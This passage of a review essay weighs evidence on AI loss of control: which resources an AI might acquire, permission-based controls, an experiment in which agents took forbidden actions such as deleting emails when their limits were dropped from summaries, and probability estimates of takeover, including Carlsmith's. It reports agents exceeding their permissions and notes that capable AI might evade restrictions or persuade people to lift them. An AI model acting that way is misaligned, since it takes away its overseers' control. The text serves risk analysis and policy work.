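The researchers note that neither replication study shows a model getting past a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining resources, so the review contains a little evidence about money. But an AI could become very good at stealing cryptocurrency without changing any of the eight verdicts. Readers of the review therefore learn most about an AI's ability to get human help, less about computers and almost nothing about money.

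*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) is a research agenda that comes closer to covering all three. It lists persuasion, cyberattacks and "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the abilities that an assessment of loss of control should examine. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from leading AI companies. The agenda recommends what to study but does not oblige anyone to measure these abilities.

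### Access and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research start from an AI's surroundings. They found no agreement on which capabilities would be enough for loss of control, at what level, or in what combination, so they recommend controlling things people can already observe and change.

Researchers examine what an AI is used for and where, which resources and tools it can reach (its "affordances"), and which actions it is authorised to take. An AI that can open a social media site has an affordance, but it may lack permission to post there. The AI's use matters because a failure would be far more serious if an army used it to select targets than if the army used it to transcribe old documents.

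Bengio and colleagues use a similar list: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI interacts with, such as a power grid or a payment system. A company can check all of these without knowing what its AI wants or exactly how capable it is. It can list the accounts the AI can use, the payments it can make and the machines it can start, then remove whatever the task doesn't require. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

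Stix and colleagues acknowledge that competition will push companies to relax the restrictions, and that a very capable AI might get round them or persuade someone to lift them. The list covers only access that people grant, so it would not include a stranger's unpatched server.

### An experiment on rules and opportunities

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested how an agent's surroundings combine with its knowledge of the rules. They gave five models routine tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or recovering files. They varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the limits on what it was allowed to do, and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. The agent always had a permitted way to continue.

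Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so agent software often replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers weakened the constraints by using a summary that kept the goal but left out the limits. They ran six tasks under all eight combinations of conditions, five times with each model, for 1,200 runs in total. The table shows how often an agent lost control, which the researchers define as taking an unauthorised action with an effect outside the agent.

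| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

If the effects of the two factors had just added together, the last figure would have been 9.3%. The other 45.7 percentage points come from combining them. Urgency had a much smaller effect, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

An agent can't take an action that the software doesn't offer, so the 0% rates follow from the definition and the rise to 55% is less surprising than it sounds. Comparing 9.3% with 55% is more informative, because it shows how much it matters whether an agent can see its limits when it is able to break them.

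Ten further tasks each combined an urgent goal, missing limits and an available forbidden action. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits visible, the rate fell to zero. Agents given a summary that kept the limits also never broke them in 100 runs, so summarizing alone did not cause the failures. But the 9.3% rate in the first experiment shows that visible limits aren't always enough.

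Ying and colleagues use "loss of control" for much milder events than most of the literature does. They count an agent deleting emails without permission, even if the owner can stop it at once. Stix and colleagues would call most such events "deviation", their term for harm that is limited and fairly easy to contain. Ying and colleagues also deliberately removed the limits from what the agent could see. An agent that can't see a rule isn't defying it, and an employee whose manager had removed the rule might make the same mistake. The study did not measure how often ordinary summaries lose these limits.

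The experiment is therefore weak evidence about misaligned AI but good evidence about permissions. A block in the software works whether an agent has forgotten a rule or is ignoring it. A company could count the forbidden actions its agents are technically able to take, and how many of those have no safeguard except an instruction.

### Authority that people hand over

Karnofsky's patient AI would gain power lawfully, using resources that people chose to give it. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it would need to cause loss of control. The AI could reach that state by getting around its restrictions, or people could put it there by granting it access for good commercial reasons.

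Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. People may also release independent agents on purpose, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control and full delegation out of their review, so its conclusions don't apply to either.

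This is a strong objection to arguments that treat insecure computers as essential. Securing every server would not stop a company from putting an AI in charge of its accounts. But people can usually take back what they have lawfully given, as when a bank closes an account or an employer revokes a password. For delegation to become a takeover, the AI would have to keep its power after people wanted it back. It might do so because an organisation could no longer function without it, because enough people took its side, or because it had copies on computers that its owners didn't control. Delegation could therefore replace the early steps of Karnofsky's 2022 argument more easily than the last ones.

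Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because even a perfectly aligned AI will malfunction at some point. However, the number of paths on a diagram doesn't show how likely each one is, and most malfunctions are minor. Their argument depends on a malfunction that is both serious and hard to stop. Organisations could learn something about how hard it would be to stop one by withdrawing an AI's access for a day as practice, then recording how long that took and which work was interrupted.

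### Why the chances can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an AI has a 0.5 chance of getting each of three resources: enough computers, enough money and enough human help. The numbers are only an illustration. If it needs all three, and getting one doesn't affect its chance of getting another, its chance of success is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If any one of them is enough, it fails only when it gets none:

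1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

If the AI has an independent 0.5 chance of getting each of the three resources, its chance of getting what it needs is one in eight if it needs all three and seven in eight if it needs only one. An AI with money could rent computers, so it wouldn't need to break into them, but it would still need people to sell to it or work for it. A more realistic rule might therefore be that the AI needs human help, plus either money or computers it can break into. That gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.375.

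The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because one skill can help with several resources. An AI that is good at finding software flaws could break into computers and steal cryptocurrency, and one that is good at deception could get both passwords and helpers. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the AI has such a skill, and that its chance of getting each resource is 0.9 with the skill and 0.1 without it. The overall chance for each resource is still 0.5, but the combined chances change.

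| What the AI needs | Independent chances | One shared skill |
|---|---|---|
| All three resources | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| Human help and either of the others | 0.375 | 0.455 |
| Any two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one | 0.875 | 0.635 |

When the same skill helps the AI get several resources, it is more likely to get all of them and also more likely to get none. If one skill alone decided whether it got each resource, all four rows would be 0.5. Evidence about such a skill therefore matters more than its effect on any one resource suggests, because it changes the chances of getting several.

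Getting one resource can also make the others harder to get. A very large theft would bring in money, but it would put banks, police and hosting companies on alert. How much is enough also depends on the scale of the operation, since an income that keeps one small model running would not pay for a million copies.

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties fit together. This is sensible, but it is in tension with their description of the properties as necessary contributors. If loss of control required all eight, the case for it could be no stronger than the case for the weakest property, which they judge "weakly implausible". But at least one of them, replication, doesn't seem necessary for an AI that gains power while running on its developer's own computers.

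### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known attempt to multiply such chances comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is one of the works from which Uuk and colleagues drew their properties. It concerns AI systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and an understanding of how power works in the world. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

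1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

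0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The premises don't have to be independent, because each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. The hard part is judging the figures. To estimate the fifth, someone has to imagine a world where misaligned AI systems have already done enormous damage, and ask what that implies about their abilities and people's defences.

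Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that people tend to give every stage of an argument a moderate probability without fully taking the earlier stages into account, and that they forget other routes to the same outcome. Splitting an argument into more stages can then make almost anything look unlikely. Six stages at 80% each give 26% when multiplied together, and twelve give 7%. Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's figures were too high. Reviewers who put their own numbers on the premises reached totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

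With a spread that wide, the total reflects the estimator's judgment more than it reflects facts about AI. The list of premises is still useful for locating disagreements. Computers, money and human help matter mainly to the fifth premise and somewhat to the fourth. If better evidence raised the fifth from 40% to 80%, Carlsmith's original total would double to about 10%. If it lowered the fifth to 10%, the total would fall to about 1.3%. Even excellent evidence about these resources would not make the first three premises less uncertain.

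### What developers have to measure

The European Union's main guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later.

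Developers that follow the code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also consider a model's propensities and affordances. Stix and colleagues report that the code mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking, among other things, in relation to loss of control.

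The tests have to seriously try to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools or more computing power. They must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes. This matters for tests of resource conditions because their results can depend heavily on the set-up. In the tests on cryptocurrency contracts, for instance, some agents started with plenty of money and others had to obtain it.

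Many developers also have their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and finds that they share thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection for model weights, and restrictions on how people can use a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, biological and other weapons, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment.

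Both documents therefore cover abilities that an AI could use to get computers and human help, but neither has a separate category for getting money. A developer might examine theft under cyberattacks and fraud under manipulation, though money earned lawfully wouldn't fit either of those categories.

Google DeepMind also classifies cyberattacks and manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use its models. A test of hacking ability is informative whether a person or the model chooses the target, but safeguards against misuse may not work against a misaligned model. Refusing criminals' requests, for example, doesn't stop a model from acting without being asked. For these misuse risks, the framework requires the company to judge its safeguards adequate before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before it uses the model internally. Attacks can happen during internal use too, as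 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Google DeepMind's rules on misalignment do cover high-risk internal use.

The larger omission is the supply of resources outside the company. The four risks in the code and the four areas in Google DeepMind's framework concern what a model might do or help people do, and include no count of poorly secured GPU machines, exposed passwords or sellers who skip identity checks. A single developer could hardly produce these figures because they depend on thousands of other organisations. Security companies already scan the internet for servers that need a PHP update, and a government could pay them to look for exposed GPU machines in the same way.
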